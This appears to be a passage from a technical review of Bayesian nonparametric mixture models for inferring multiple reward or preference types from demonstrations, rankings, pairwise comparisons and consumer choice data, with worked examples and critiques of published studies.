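With a planning-based likelihood, the stick update stays the same because it depends only on the z_ij. The reward update no longer works because the product of the prior and the likelihood doesn't have a known form. As a result, the assignment update also lacks the average over q(R_j) that it needs. There are three common replacements.

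The analyst can replace q(R_j) with a point estimate, the single most probable reward. This takes the least computation, but it loses the automatic penalty for unnecessary types. At their most probable rewards, separate types for A and B make the twenty choices 1.02 times as probable as a shared type does. The exact calculation, which averages over rewards, favours the shared type by a factor of 2.3. Including the prior density at each estimate does not fix this, because the density depends on the units of the reward.

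A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over rewards with a normal distribution centred at the most probable reward, whose log density has the same curvature as the log posterior there. For A and B together, this gives a reward difference of 1.50 with standard deviation 0.55, where the exact values are 1.61 and 0.58. The corresponding factor in favour of a shared type is 2.4, compared with the exact 2.3. The approximation can be less accurate at a kink in Q*, where the curvature is misleading, or when several separate rewards explain the same behaviour, since one normal distribution cannot cover them all.

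The program gives q(R_j) a fixed form, such as a normal distribution with mean m_j and standard deviation s_j. It draws R_j = m_j + s_j ε with random ε, plans for that reward, and uses the derivative of the log-likelihood to adjust m_j and s_j. These gradient estimates are noisy but correct on average if the planning is exact, so many small steps lead to a good fit.

With 20 retained types and one draw for each, a gradient step requires computing 20 plans, while a sweep of DPM-BIRL with five types requires about six. The program can compute the 20 plans in parallel and use them to score every demonstrator under every type, so it doesn't need separate proposals for new types. Any saving therefore comes from needing fewer steps, and is likely to be smaller than in an ordinary mixture, where variational updates have closed forms.

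Bighashdel and colleagues considered variational inference for neural-network rewards but rejected it because it restricts the family of distributions and requires truncation. The need for truncation is a weak objection, given the truncation bound. The restriction on the family applies mainly to closed-form updates, but a useful distribution over all of their network's more than 260,000 weights would still be hard to fit. An analyst could instead optimize the layers that all types share and keep a distribution only over each type's final linear weights.

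### Expectation-maximization with a restaurant prior

Several methods keep the CRP and fit the rewards by optimization. They use the maximum-entropy likelihood, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* recommends this likelihood because the Boltzmann likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate action choices, so a trajectory's probability depends on how many choice points it passes through. With linear rewards, the maximum-entropy gradient is also simply the difference between the demonstrators' feature totals and the totals expected under the current reward.

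Rajasekaran and colleagues add one candidate type on every pass, with a reward drawn from the prior. The probability that a demonstration belongs to a type is proportional to the type's current size, or α for the candidate, times the probability of the demonstration under that type's reward. They then resample from these probabilities, which removes types with very little probability, and take one gradient step on each reward instead of fully solving each inverse problem.

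On Choi and Kim's 8 × 8 grid, the method needed an average of 7 iterations to reach the right number of types, compared with 13 for DPM-BIRL. These figures don't measure running time. Each of the three rewards had only one trajectory, so the right answer was to put every trajectory in its own type, and the test does not show whether the method groups trajectories correctly.

Their driving experiments are more informative. In a simulated five-lane road with 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives, the CRP version started with many types and reached the correct two in under 20 iterations. Expectation-maximization with the number of types fixed at two often put all 50 drives in one type. In a more realistic robot simulator, again with 25 drives of each style, the CRP version returned five types with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two largest matched the evasive and aggressive styles. Rajasekaran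 and colleagues attribute the other ten drives to inconsistencies in the controller that generated them and consider it an advantage that the method set them aside, but the number of types was still higher than the number of driving styles in the simulation.

They used α = 3 and found similar results up to α = 10. For 50 drives, the expected number of types under the prior is about 9 at α = 3 and 18 at α = 10, so the styles must have differed clearly enough in the data to outweigh the prior. With a low α, the program tended to get stuck in a local optimum early on.

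Bighashdel and colleagues use a network with five hidden layers of 256 units and a separate linear output for each type. One of their two CRP algorithms computes a weight for every type and then samples one, while the other accepts or rejects a single candidate. In their hardest test, each cell of a 32 × 32 grid had one of two colours, and the reward depended on whether four or five cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block had the first colour. With three types and six random environments, both algorithms lost much less value than DPM-BIRL. But DPM-BIRL requires a reward that is linear in the features, which this one is not, so the result is evidence for the network more than for the clustering method.

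They also varied the true number of types from one to six, with 16 trajectories for each. The versions that fixed the number at two or five did worse when that number was wrong, while the two CRP versions changed less. This is better evidence for inferring the number of types, because all four versions share the same network.

In a test with three true types and 48 trajectories, α between 0.5 and 1 gave the best results. These values imply a prior expectation of 2.9 to 4.5 types, so the best α was roughly the one an analyst would choose if they already knew the true number. Larger values gave too many types. The prior still mattered in this problem, unlike in Rajasekaran and colleagues' driving tests.

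The sampling version also makes types with one member hard to keep. An existing type's weight is proportional to its number of *other* members, so a trajectory that is alone in its type gives that type a weight of zero. The trajectory then has to join another type or start a new one with a newly initialized output. Neal found the same defect in the crude Gibbs sampler. In the accept-or-reject version, a lone trajectory can stay in its type.

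Both methods treat the assignments probabilistically but give each reward a single best value, so they lose the penalty for unnecessary types. The CRP and the chance that a random new reward fits well limit the number of types instead. The final count varies between runs, but that variation is not a posterior distribution.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* moves further from the Bayesian model. It combines the maximum-entropy problem for all types with a term that rewards uneven type proportions:

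Σ_j ρ_j log ρ_j

This term is 0 when everyone has the same type, −0.64 when A and B share a type and C has a different one, and −1.10 when all three have different types. The program maximizes the sum, so the term favours fewer types. It replaces the Dirichlet process prior, and α does not appear in the final problem, so the analyst cannot adjust how readily new types appear. Because the term depends only on the proportions, it has the same value for 3 travellers as for 300, whereas the log prior of a partition under the CRP changes with the number of people.

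The experiment simulated a robot arm sorting onions, either by picking up and inspecting each one or by rolling the gripper over many at once. Across five runs at each sample size, the learned rewards were consistently closer to the true ones than DPM-BIRL's were. Most runs found two types, but a few found only one. The table shows how many of the 12 blemished and 12 good onions the arm put in the reject bin.

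| Reward from | Inspecting: blemished / good | Rolling: blemished / good |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 4 / 0 | 8 / 4 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 3 / 0 | 6 / 4 |
| DPM-BIRL | 2 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Expectation-maximization | 3 / 1 | 5 / 4 |

The maximum-entropy method comes closest to the expert, but it leads the others by only one or two onions in each column. With this method, the arm also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because the learned weight on the feature for already inspected onions was too small.

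Some later deep mixtures still fix the number of types in advance. For example, *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition* (Feng, Jiang and Tang, 2024) uses expectation-maximization to fit a neural network for each reward of a radar that switches between tasks such as searching and tracking.

### Clustering behaviour before learning rewards

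CoMI-IRL, a method by Mone and colleagues, groups trajectories into types before learning any rewards, rather than inferring both jointly. It first trains a neural network to turn each trajectory into a vector. The training passes every trajectory through the network twice with different random units switched off, then pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes them away from those of other trajectories. The method next links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for separate or densely connected groups, choosing the settings whose grouping changes least when they are varied slightly. Finally, it learns one reward for each group with a standard single-reward method.

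The test used five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each of three or six trained policies. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Ess-InfoGAIL is a neural method that needs the number of types in advance and a few labelled demonstrations.

| Robot task | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 types |
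|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Walker | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Grouping the raw trajectories with the same graph method but without the network scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper and 0.93 on HalfCheetah, so the network was important only for Reacher and Walker.

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to one of six targets. The true reward depends only on the distance from the tip to the target, so there are six reward types, but CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because it split the demonstrations for each target by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues regard this split as a discovery about the data, and a user who wants to choose the elbow position would agree. When they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value, the average distance from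 the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A method that groups by movement can also make the opposite error and put drivers with different destinations in one group because they share a road. After clustering, an analyst could look for wrongly split groups by fitting a shared reward to each pair and merging the pair if that reward explains both groups nearly as well as separate rewards. This would bring back part of the joint inference, but only for a few pairs of groups.

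Mone and colleagues argue that the Bayesian alternative is impractical here. They estimate that one Gibbs iteration with planning would take about 50 hours for 30,000 recorded steps, compared with about two hours for their whole method. That is six seconds per step, so the estimate apparently assumes a new plan for every step. A program that stored the plan for each type until its reward changed would compute far fewer plans. They also ran a version without planning, which put nearly everything into one type on Reacher, Pusher and Hopper. That version groups single steps by subgoal, as Michini and How do, so its failure is not evidence against a Dirichlet process mixture that groups whole trajectories by reward.

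### Choosing between sampling and approximation

A practical way to estimate the run time is to time one plan and multiply by 260,000, the number of plans in the example with 100 demonstrators. The run takes about 45 minutes if each plan takes a hundredth of a second, seven hours at a tenth of a second, three days at one second, and about 18 days at six seconds. Below roughly a tenth of a second per plan, there is little reason not to sample, especially if the study's main result is the number of types or whether particular people share a type.

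Above that, the choice depends on the purpose. To predict or imitate behaviour, an approximation from many random starts is usually good enough. If it wrongly merges A and B, it predicts that both will choose the fast route 82% of the time, instead of the 83% and 75% from separate estimates. To count types, the analyst can use the approximation to find a few good groupings and compare them using Laplace estimates, which in the travellers example came within about 5% of the exact ratio. If there is time for sampling, a few chains can start from the best of these groupings. At least one should start somewhere else, since chains that all begin at the approximate solution may share its mistakes.

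## Fitting rankings and pairwise comparisons

Many studies ask people to rank options or choose between them instead of recording how they carry out a task. The likelihood then requires no planning, because the probability of a ranking depends only on the scores of the options in it. This removes most of the computation. For some models, the probability of starting a new type can also be computed exactly, whereas a planning-based sampler such as DPM-BIRL can handle this step only with random draws.

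### Three models of preference

Give option k a reward r_k and a weight w_k = exp(r_k). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers option k to option l with probability

w_k / (w_k + w_l)

This equals 1/(1 + exp(−(r_k − r_l))), so the travellers' choices between the fast and scenic routes already follow a Bradley–Terry model.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of n options. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. If k_1, …, k_n is the ranking from best to worst, its probability is

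Π_i w_{k_i} / (w_{k_i} + w_{k_{i+1}} + … + w_{k_n})

For a person who lists only their top t options, the product stops after t choices. The options can be whole trajectories, in which case each reward is a sum along the trajectory. The rewards can also depend on attributes such as price, as in economists' choice models.

The Mallows model has no weights. Each type has a consensus ranking c and a precision θ, and the probability of a ranking x falls with its distance d from the consensus:

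exp(−(θ/n) d(x, c)) / Z_n(θ)

Z_n(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The Kendall distance counts the pairs of options whose order differs between x and c. The footrule distance adds up the number of places each option moves between x and c.

Suppose the travellers can also take a cheap route. The table uses Plackett–Luce weights of 6 for fast, 3 for cheap and 1 for scenic. Its Mallows model uses the consensus ranking fast, cheap, scenic, the Kendall distance and θ = 2.08, so each reversed pair halves the probability.

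| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Reversed pairs | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap, scenic | 45.0% | 0 | 38.1% |
| Cheap, fast, scenic | 25.7% | 1 | 19.0% |
| Fast, scenic, cheap | 15.0% | 1 | 19.0% |
| Scenic, fast, cheap | 6.7% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Cheap, scenic, fast | 4.3% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Scenic, cheap, fast | 3.3% | 3 | 4.8% |

Under the Plackett–Luce model, swapping fast and cheap is more likely than swapping cheap and scenic, because fast and cheap are closer in weight. The Mallows model gives both swaps the same probability. A Mallows type therefore specifies the order of a group's rewards but not the sizes of the differences between them.

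### Plackett–Luce types and a race between options

The Plackett–Luce weights are hard for a sampler to update directly because each denominator sums several of them. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences*, solve this by treating each ranking as the finishing order of a race, where option k's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution with rate w_k. This gives exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

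Let Z_i be the time between one finish and the next. If the program treats these times as unknowns alongside the weights, the weights separate and a gamma prior becomes conjugate. The Gibbs sampler then alternates between two draws:

1. Draw each Z_i from an exponential distribution whose rate is the total weight of the options still in the race.
2. Draw each w_k from a gamma distribution. Its shape is the prior shape plus the number of lists that include option k, and its rate is the prior rate plus the total time option k spent in the races.

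Suppose one person ranks the fast route first, the cheap route second and the scenic route third, and the current weights are 6, 3 and 1 in that order. The three waiting times average 1/10, 1/4 and 1. If the draws equal these averages and the prior shape and rate are both 1, the next weights have means of 2/1.1 = 1.82 for fast, 2/1.35 = 1.48 for cheap and 2/2.35 = 0.85 for scenic. These means are fairly close to equal, as they should be after only one ranking.

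In the mixture, each type has its own weights, and a Dirichlet process prior governs who has which type. Caron and colleagues applied this model to 53,757 applicants to Irish degree programmes in 2000, who each ranked up to ten of 533 programmes. Colleges often added programmes after the official list came out, so the model allows for unlimited options and gives the unseen ones a combined weight.

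If each type drew its own pool of programmes from a continuous distribution, no programme could belong to two types. Any two applicants with a programme in common would then have to share a type, which would produce a few very large types. Caron and colleagues avoid this by linking every type to a common pool, within which each type has its own weights. The hierarchical DP solves the same problem for reward types.

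The posterior had around 35 types. In a representative grouping, 25 of them had at least 1,225 members. Many types grouped applicants by subject, such as medicine with 1,701 applicants and law with 1,273. Others grouped them by location, including types for Cork, Galway and Limerick that mixed many subjects. Computer science applicants formed one type for Dublin and another for the rest of the country.

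Caron and colleagues tested a frequent claim in the Irish press that students choose programmes for their prestige. Medicine and law both require very high exam scores, so they looked for a type of applicant who favoured both, and found none. This is evidence that students don't chase prestige across subjects, but an applicant who ranks medical schools by reputation would still belong to the medicine type.

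### The probability of a ranking under a new type

To calculate the probability that a person belongs to a new type, the Gibbs sampler needs the probability of that person's ranking, averaged over the base distribution. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) shows that for Mallows types this average is exactly 1/n!, where n is the number of items ranked.

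Their base distribution draws the consensus uniformly from the n! possible rankings and draws θ separately from a truncated exponential distribution with density p(θ). The average probability of a ranking x is then

∫ Σ_c (1/n!) × exp(−(θ/n) d(x, c)) / Z_n(θ) × p(θ) dθ

The distance must be right-invariant, meaning it does not change when the analyst renames the options. The set of distances from x to all n! rankings is then the same for every x. The sum of exp(−(θ/n) d(x, c)) over c therefore equals Z_n(θ) for every θ and cancels the denominator. Since p(θ) integrates to one, only 1/n! remains. In the three-route example, the probabilities of a particular ranking under the six possible consensus rankings are those in the Mallows column. They sum to one, so their average is 1/6.

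The cancellation follows from symmetry. Any base distribution that treats all the options alike gives every ranking of them the same probability, so the cancellation also occurs for Plackett–Luce types with independent, identically distributed weights.

This result holds only when each person gives a single ranking. Traveller A's ten journeys are ten rankings of two options, and their probability under a new type is 1/110, not (1/2!)^10 = 1/1,024, because A's choices share one reward. With several rankings per person, the analyst has to average the product of their probabilities over possible rewards, which is harder to compute.

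*Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (Meilă and Chen, 2012) proves that when people rank only their top t of n options, the probability of a ranking under a new type is (n − t)!/n!. For a list of ten Irish degree programmes, this is about 6 × 10^−28. The model gives each rank its own precision, so members of a type can agree closely on their first choice and less closely on their tenth.

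One sampler draws every precision exactly, which is slow. The other treats the number of options as infinite, so it can average over the precisions in closed form. On four artificial data sets of 5,000 rankings from ten types, the approximate sampler reached the true grouping much sooner. But it overstates the probability of joining small types, so it may leave too many of them.

For the Irish applicants, Meilă and Chen set the concentration α to 100 to obtain finer groups. One typical run had 177 types, 114 of them with a single member. Under the CRP prior with α = 100, about 100 of the 53,757 applicants would be in types of their own, so the prior alone could account for most of these. The larger types are more stable. Each of four runs had between 23 and 27 types with at least 1% of the applicants, and Caron and colleagues found 25 types that large. The two different ranking models give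 similar numbers of large types, although their total counts, 177 and about 35, are very different.

### Sampling Mallows types

The sampler of Zuccato and colleagues starts from a random partition drawn from a CRP and a random consensus for each type, then repeats these steps:

1. For each type with members, propose a new consensus by moving one option a few places and shifting the others to make room. Accept or reject it with a Metropolis–Hastings step.
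2. Every few sweeps, propose a new precision for each type in the same way.
3. For each person, set aside their current type and draw a new one. An existing type has weight n_j times the probability of the person's ranking under that type, where n_j is its number of other members. A new type has weight α/n!.
4. If the person starts a new type, draw its precision from the prior and its consensus from a Mallows distribution centred on the person's own ranking.

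The precision in step 4 is drawn from the prior because a single ranking gives no information about it. The new consensus starts close to the ranking it must fit, so the sampler should create new types more easily than DPM-BIRL does. The consensus is drawn with a short Markov chain, so the draw is slightly approximate even though the weight in step 3 is exact.

Suppose A and B rank the routes fast, cheap, scenic, and C ranks them in the opposite order. A and B share a type with the consensus and precision from the table, and α = 1. The weight for C joining that type is 2 × 0.048 = 0.095, and the weight for starting a new type is 1/6 = 0.167. One ranking of three options is weak evidence, even when it exactly reverses the consensus, so C starts a new type with a probability of only 64%, compared with 18% if C had given the same ranking as A and B.

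Many people rank only some options or only compare pairs. For each of them, the sampler fills in a complete ranking consistent with their answers and updates it on every sweep. This works with any right-invariant distance, whereas Meilă and Chen's formula for incomplete lists applies only to their version of the Mallows model.

Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people and 30 options, with three types of 50, 25 and 25 members. In 30 data sets, each person listed about eight top choices. In another 30, each person compared about 30 random pairs out of 435. The researchers compared the DP mixture with finite mixtures of two to six types, using an elbow plot to choose the number of types in the finite mixtures. An elbow plot shows how far people's rankings are from their type's consensus for each number of types, and the analyst looks for the number beyond which this distance stops falling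 quickly. The table counts the data sets in which each method found three types.

| Data from each person | DP mixture: correct | Elbow plot: correct | Elbow plot: wrong | Elbow plot: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 top choices | 28 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| About 30 comparisons | 26 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

In the data sets where the DP mixture found three types, it grouped people about as well as a finite mixture given the correct number. The adjusted Rand index was 0.792 for the DP mixture and 0.791 for the finite mixture with comparisons, and 0.853 and 0.850 with top choices.

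The elbow plot is a weak baseline because the analyst judges it by eye, and a formal criterion for choosing the number of types might have done better. The researchers also used α = 0.025, for which the expected number of types among 100 people under the CRP is only 1.1. They note that the posterior often overestimates the number of types, especially when α is large. The good results may therefore depend on a small α, and anyone using the method should try several values.

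They then used ratings from the MovieLens website. They kept 206 users and 50 films, turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons, and hid one comparison per user. With α = 0.007, the posterior gave about 98% probability to two types. The elbow plot could have supported two, six or eight. They then summarized the co-clustering matrix, which holds the posterior probability that each pair of users shares a type. This gave one type of 124 users with an average age of 32.1 and another of 82 users with an average age of 26.0. About 30% of the first group were women, compared with 12% of the second.

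The DP mixture and a finite mixture with two types both gave the hidden comparisons an average probability of 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5, so inferring the number of types made no difference to the predictions here. The study does not include predictions from a single-type model, so it is unclear whether dividing the users improved them.

### Grouping the options too

Each type in a Plackett–Luce mixture needs a separate weight for every option, which is a lot to estimate when there are hundreds. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (Santi, Friel and Vitelli, 2026) groups people into types and options into blocks, and all the options in a block share one weight within each type. With 5 types, 200 options and 10 blocks, the model has 50 weights instead of 1,000. The same blocks apply to every type, so two options can share a block only if every type values them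 about equally.

The model infers the number of types and the number of blocks, but not with a DP. Each has its own Gnedin process prior, which is a mixture of finite mixtures with β = 1 and a particular prior on the number of types in the population. That number is finite but has a long-tailed distribution. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 is the prior probability that there is only one type. If n people already have K types, the next person starts a new one with probability

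K(K − γ) / [n(n + γ)]

After 100 people and five types, the probability that the next person starts a new type is 0.2% under the Gnedin prior with γ = 0.5, compared with 1.0% under a DP with α = 1. The Gnedin prior makes new types less likely after many people have been observed.

Santi and colleagues simulated data sets with 120 people, 160 options, three types and four blocks, and ran two chains from different starting points on each. When the types and blocks differed strongly, the chains agreed on the numbers of types and blocks in 31 of 32 data sets. When the differences were weak, the chains agreed in one of 16 data sets if people ranked 16 options, and in nine of 16 if people ranked 64.

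The real data came from tumours, not people. Each of 2,617 tumour samples provided a ranking of 1,247 genes by activity, and the model used the top 500. It found 19 or 20 types of sample and about 259 blocks of genes, while the same model without blocks found 12 types. A likely reason is that the prior penalises a new type less when it has 259 weights instead of 1,247, so the model can make finer distinctions. The number of types can therefore depend on how the analyst describes the options, even when the rankings are the same.

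### How long the rankings must be

If each person compares the same two options once, we can learn only the share of people who prefer each option. Longer rankings also show which preferences occur together.

Even rankings of three options can be too short to distinguish two populations. Suppose there is a quiet route in addition to the other three. In one population, half the people rank the routes fast, cheap, scenic, quiet, and the other half rank them cheap, fast, quiet, scenic. In another, half rank them fast, cheap, quiet, scenic, and the other half cheap, fast, scenic, quiet. If each person ranks only three of the four routes, the two populations produce the same data. A ranking of all four would show whether the people who prefer fast to cheap also prefer scenic to quiet.

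*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general result by Zhao and colleagues. For k Plackett–Luce types and rankings of m options, some different mixtures give identical probabilities whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. Two types therefore require at least four options per ranking, three types at least six, and four types at least eight. The result assumes that each ranking's type is drawn separately. If several rankings are known to come from one person with a stable type, together they act like a longer ranking. A DP prior does not remove the problem, because when two mixtures give the data the same probability, only the prior determines their relative posterior weight.

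### Human feedback for language models

Developers of language models often show people two responses to a prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to these preferences. The usual model gives everyone the same reward function. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that if the preferences come from several groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no richer reward function can remove.

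Shen and colleagues fit K reward models at once, with K chosen by the researcher and a network that sets the proportion of each type according to the prompt. Training also minimizes a penalty, Σ ρ log ρ over the proportions for each prompt, which pushes them towards equality so that no single reward model dominates. The penalty therefore spreads the data over all K types, including any that aren't needed to fit the data, whereas the CRP favors large types. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* maximizes the same expression over the whole population in order to use fewer types.

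Other methods build the mixture into direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. Li and colleagues give each of k types its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters on a shared language model, and fit the adapters by expectation-maximization. They too leave the choice of k to the researcher. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) also use expectation-maximization, but they assign each annotator to a single type based on all of that person's comparisons.

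Li and colleagues simulated preferences from two, three or four types. Pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four types, but longer rankings did recover them. Since people seldom rank eight responses, they generate extra responses with the original language model and place them, unordered, below the ones people ranked. On one data set, a trained scorer put over 81% of the extra responses below the existing ones and none in the top two places. They also report better grouping than a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. But no person had compared the extra responses with the originals, so part of the added information is an assumption about what people would have preferred.

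The types in these studies need not be groups of people, except in the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. Shen and colleagues built two of their data sets by turning ratings on each of several criteria, such as helpfulness, into comparisons, so a type in those data may be a criterion that everyone shares. Li and colleagues likewise assign a type to each ranking, so one person's rankings can have different types.

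An analyst could replace the fixed number of types with a DP prior, but clustering single comparisons would give little evidence about how many types there are. If the base distribution treats the responses alike, a new type gives any comparison probability 1/2. The likelihood then favours an existing type that predicts the comparison with 95% confidence by a factor of only 1.9, so the number of types would depend heavily on α. Clustering annotators, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, would combine the evidence from all of each person's comparisons, if the data set records who made them.

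## Fitting choice data in economics and marketing

Economists and marketing researchers were estimating several reward functions from one data set long before inverse reinforcement learning researchers did. Their data are purchases, journeys and survey answers, and they call rewards utilities. They usually want to forecast demand, so they care more about how tastes vary across a population than about who has which taste. The components in some of their Dirichlet process models therefore don't represent types of people.

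### The mixed logit model

In a mixed logit model, also called a random-coefficient logit model, each person i has a taste vector β_i. It contains one weight for each attribute of an option, such as price or travel time. If x_k lists the attributes of option k, the option's reward for person i is the weighted sum β_i·x_k, and the person chooses it with probability

exp(β_i·x_k) / Σ_l exp(β_i·x_l)

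This is the Boltzmann likelihood with η = 1 and no planning. Tastes have an unknown distribution f in the population, and the probability of one person's whole record is

∫ f(β) Π_t P(choice t | β) dβ

The product is inside the integral because a person keeps the same tastes across all their choices, as in a model that clusters demonstrators. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, cite McFadden and Train's theorem that a mixed logit can come as close as desired to any model in which people maximize a random utility. The theorem proves only that a suitable f exists, so the analyst still has to find it.

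Researchers usually assume that weights follow a normal distribution across people. It has few parameters, but it has only one peak and always extends to both sides of zero, which implies that some people would rather pay more when it is used for the weight on price. A log-normal distribution avoids the wrong sign, but its thick tail implies that a few people have enormous weights.

Latent-class models are finite mixtures with one taste vector for each class of people. Vij and Krueger report that most studies stop at three or four classes, and that the largest number they know of is thirty. An alternative is to lay a grid of points over the space of tastes and estimate only the proportion of people at each point. Train fitted grids with as many as 233,280 points in 31 minutes, but his results depended considerably on where he placed the points. Vij and Krueger therefore estimate the positions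 of the grid lines too, whereas a DP needs neither a grid nor a preset number of classes.

### Identical tastes or a smooth distribution

An analyst can use a DP in a mixed logit in two ways, and the resulting models are easy to confuse. In the discrete model, the DP generates the tastes themselves:

- G ~ DP(α, G_0)
- β_i ~ G
- person i's choices follow the logit formula with β_i

Earlier sections applied this model to rewards. People with the same taste vector form a type, and the population distribution is a weighted sum of point masses, f(β) = Σ_j ρ_j δ(β_j).

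In the smooth model, the DP generates the means and covariances of normal distributions, and each person then draws an individual taste vector from one of them:

- G ~ DP(α, G_0)
- (μ_i, Σ_i) ~ G
- β_i ~ N(μ_i, Σ_i)
- person i's choices follow the logit formula with β_i

The population distribution is now a continuous density, f(β) = Σ_j ρ_j N(β; μ_j, Σ_j). Two people in the same component have similar but never identical tastes. A single skewed peak in the density may require several components.

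The discrete model is for identifying which people want the same thing, and the smooth model is for estimating the distribution of tastes. With α = 1, the probability that travellers A and B share a reward is 69% under the discrete model. It is zero under the smooth model, even if they certainly belong to the same component.

The distinction matters more as each person's record grows. If A and B kept choosing the fast route at their present rates of 90% and 80%, the factor in favour of a shared reward would fall from 2.3 to about 1.15 after 100 journeys each. After 1,000 journeys each, the data would favour separate rewards by about 17 million to one. Hardly any two people have exactly the same taste, so the discrete model will separate nearly everyone if their records are long enough. The smooth model can keep A and B in one component and estimate each person's taste more precisely.

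Kim and colleagues fitted the discrete model to simulated shoppers and saw the same kind of splitting. They sampled with Neal's Algorithm 5, which Choi and Kim later used for DPM-BIRL. Each simulated population had two groups, but tastes also varied within each group, with a normal distribution in two data sets and a strongly skewed one in the other two. Every household made 21 purchases.

| Variation within groups | Households | Most probable number of types |
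|---|---|---|
| Normal | 150 | 8 |
| Normal | 400 | 14 |
| Skewed | 150 | 9 |
| Skewed | 400 | 18 |

The prior did not cause these high counts, since it gave α a mean of 0.125, and at that value the expected number of types among 150 households is 1.7. The model used many types because a few point masses cannot represent a spread of tastes. Kim and colleagues found that a smoothed version of the estimated distribution had two humps in the right places, though it reproduced the skewed shapes poorly with 150 households.

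For the detergent purchases of 429 households, the most probable number of types was 42. When Kim and colleagues assigned each household to its most probable component, after correcting for changes in the numbering of components during the run, only three components received any households. The same step had recovered both groups perfectly in the two larger simulations. The average price weight was −1.3 in the first segment and about −4.9 in the other two, so households in those two responded much more strongly to price. The published segment sizes of 278, 201 and 13 add up to 492, more than the 429 households in the data, so at least one figure must be wrong.

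Burda, Harding and Hausman (2008), in *A Bayesian Mixed Logit-Probit Model for Multinomial Choice*, fitted the smooth model to the supermarket trips of 675 Houston households over 24 months. One taste weight applied to the product of price and distance, and another to distance alone. The sampler used about 18 components on average, but the estimated taste distribution had only three visible peaks. Most households cared little about either variable. One smaller group would travel further for lower prices, and another would pay more to shop nearby. Burda and colleagues do not treat the 18 components as types of shopper. They estimate the taste distribution by averaging over the mixtures, which change at every step of the sampler.

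Burda and colleagues varied α from 0.5 to 100, and the shape, means and variances of the distribution stayed much the same, although larger values added small local features. The peaks depended more on other modeling choices. When the analysis ignored households' preferences for particular stores, the distribution broke up into many peaks. They also capped the variance of each component, because otherwise one component tended to spread out and smooth away the detail.

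They add that the estimate resembles a plot of tastes fitted separately to each household, and that the plot was not used in the computation. But they used those separate fits as starting values and to guide the prior on component variances, so the resemblance is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Li and Ansari (2013), in *A Bayesian Semiparametric Approach for Endogeneity and Heterogeneity in Choice Models*, also use a DP mixture of normals for some of the tastes. They also address the bias in the estimated weight on price that arises when companies set prices in response to demand conditions the analyst can't see. Peter Rossi's R package bayesm includes a multinomial logit with a DP mixture of normals, which can have up to one component per person. Tchumtchoua and Dey (2007), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Random Coefficients Discrete Choice Models*, let a DP prior on tastes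 vary with consumers' observed characteristics, as in the dependent priors described earlier.

### Motorists choosing between routes

Krueger and colleagues returned to the discrete model in 2018 and compared it with the standard alternatives on held-out choices. They cut the stick off after 150 types. With the α they eventually estimated, the truncation bound is about 0.005, so this hardly matters. The prior on α was a gamma distribution with mean 4, and the base distribution was normal with standard deviation 5 for each taste weight, or half of such a normal where the sign was known. They fitted the model by expectation-maximization, repeating three updates until the log posterior improved by less than 0.01%:

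1. For each person and each type k, multiply α^(k−1)/(1 + α)^k by the probability of the person's choices under β_k. Rescale the results to sum to one over the types.
2. Refit each β_k to everyone's choices as an ordinary logit, weighting each person by their probability of having type k and adding the log of the base distribution as a penalty.
3. Update α with a one-dimensional search.

The factor α^(k−1)/(1 + α)^k is the average length of the kth piece of the stick, and it depends on α but not on how many people already have type k. With α = 11.7, the estimate for the motorists, the first type's average share is 7.9%, the second's is 7.3%, and each later one is smaller. If half of the motorists had one taste, the algorithm would probably use several near-copies of it, so the number of components in the fit would be a poor guide to the number of tastes.

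They first tested the method on four simulated data sets, each with 2,000 travellers who made eight choices apiece among three options. Tastes for travel time varied continuously, with one peak in two of the data sets, two peaks in another and three in the last. After smoothing, the estimated distributions had the right peaks. The expected number of types did not indicate how many peaks there were, since it was 41 and 42 for the single-peaked data sets, 46 for the one with two peaks and 44 for the one with three.

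The real data came from a German government survey in which 455 motorists made 3,579 choices between two routes. The routes differed in free-flow driving time, time in congestion, access time, risk of a serious delay, and cost. Krueger and colleagues fitted the latent-class model with up to 15 classes and compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Six classes scored best on the stricter criterion, and 14 on the other.

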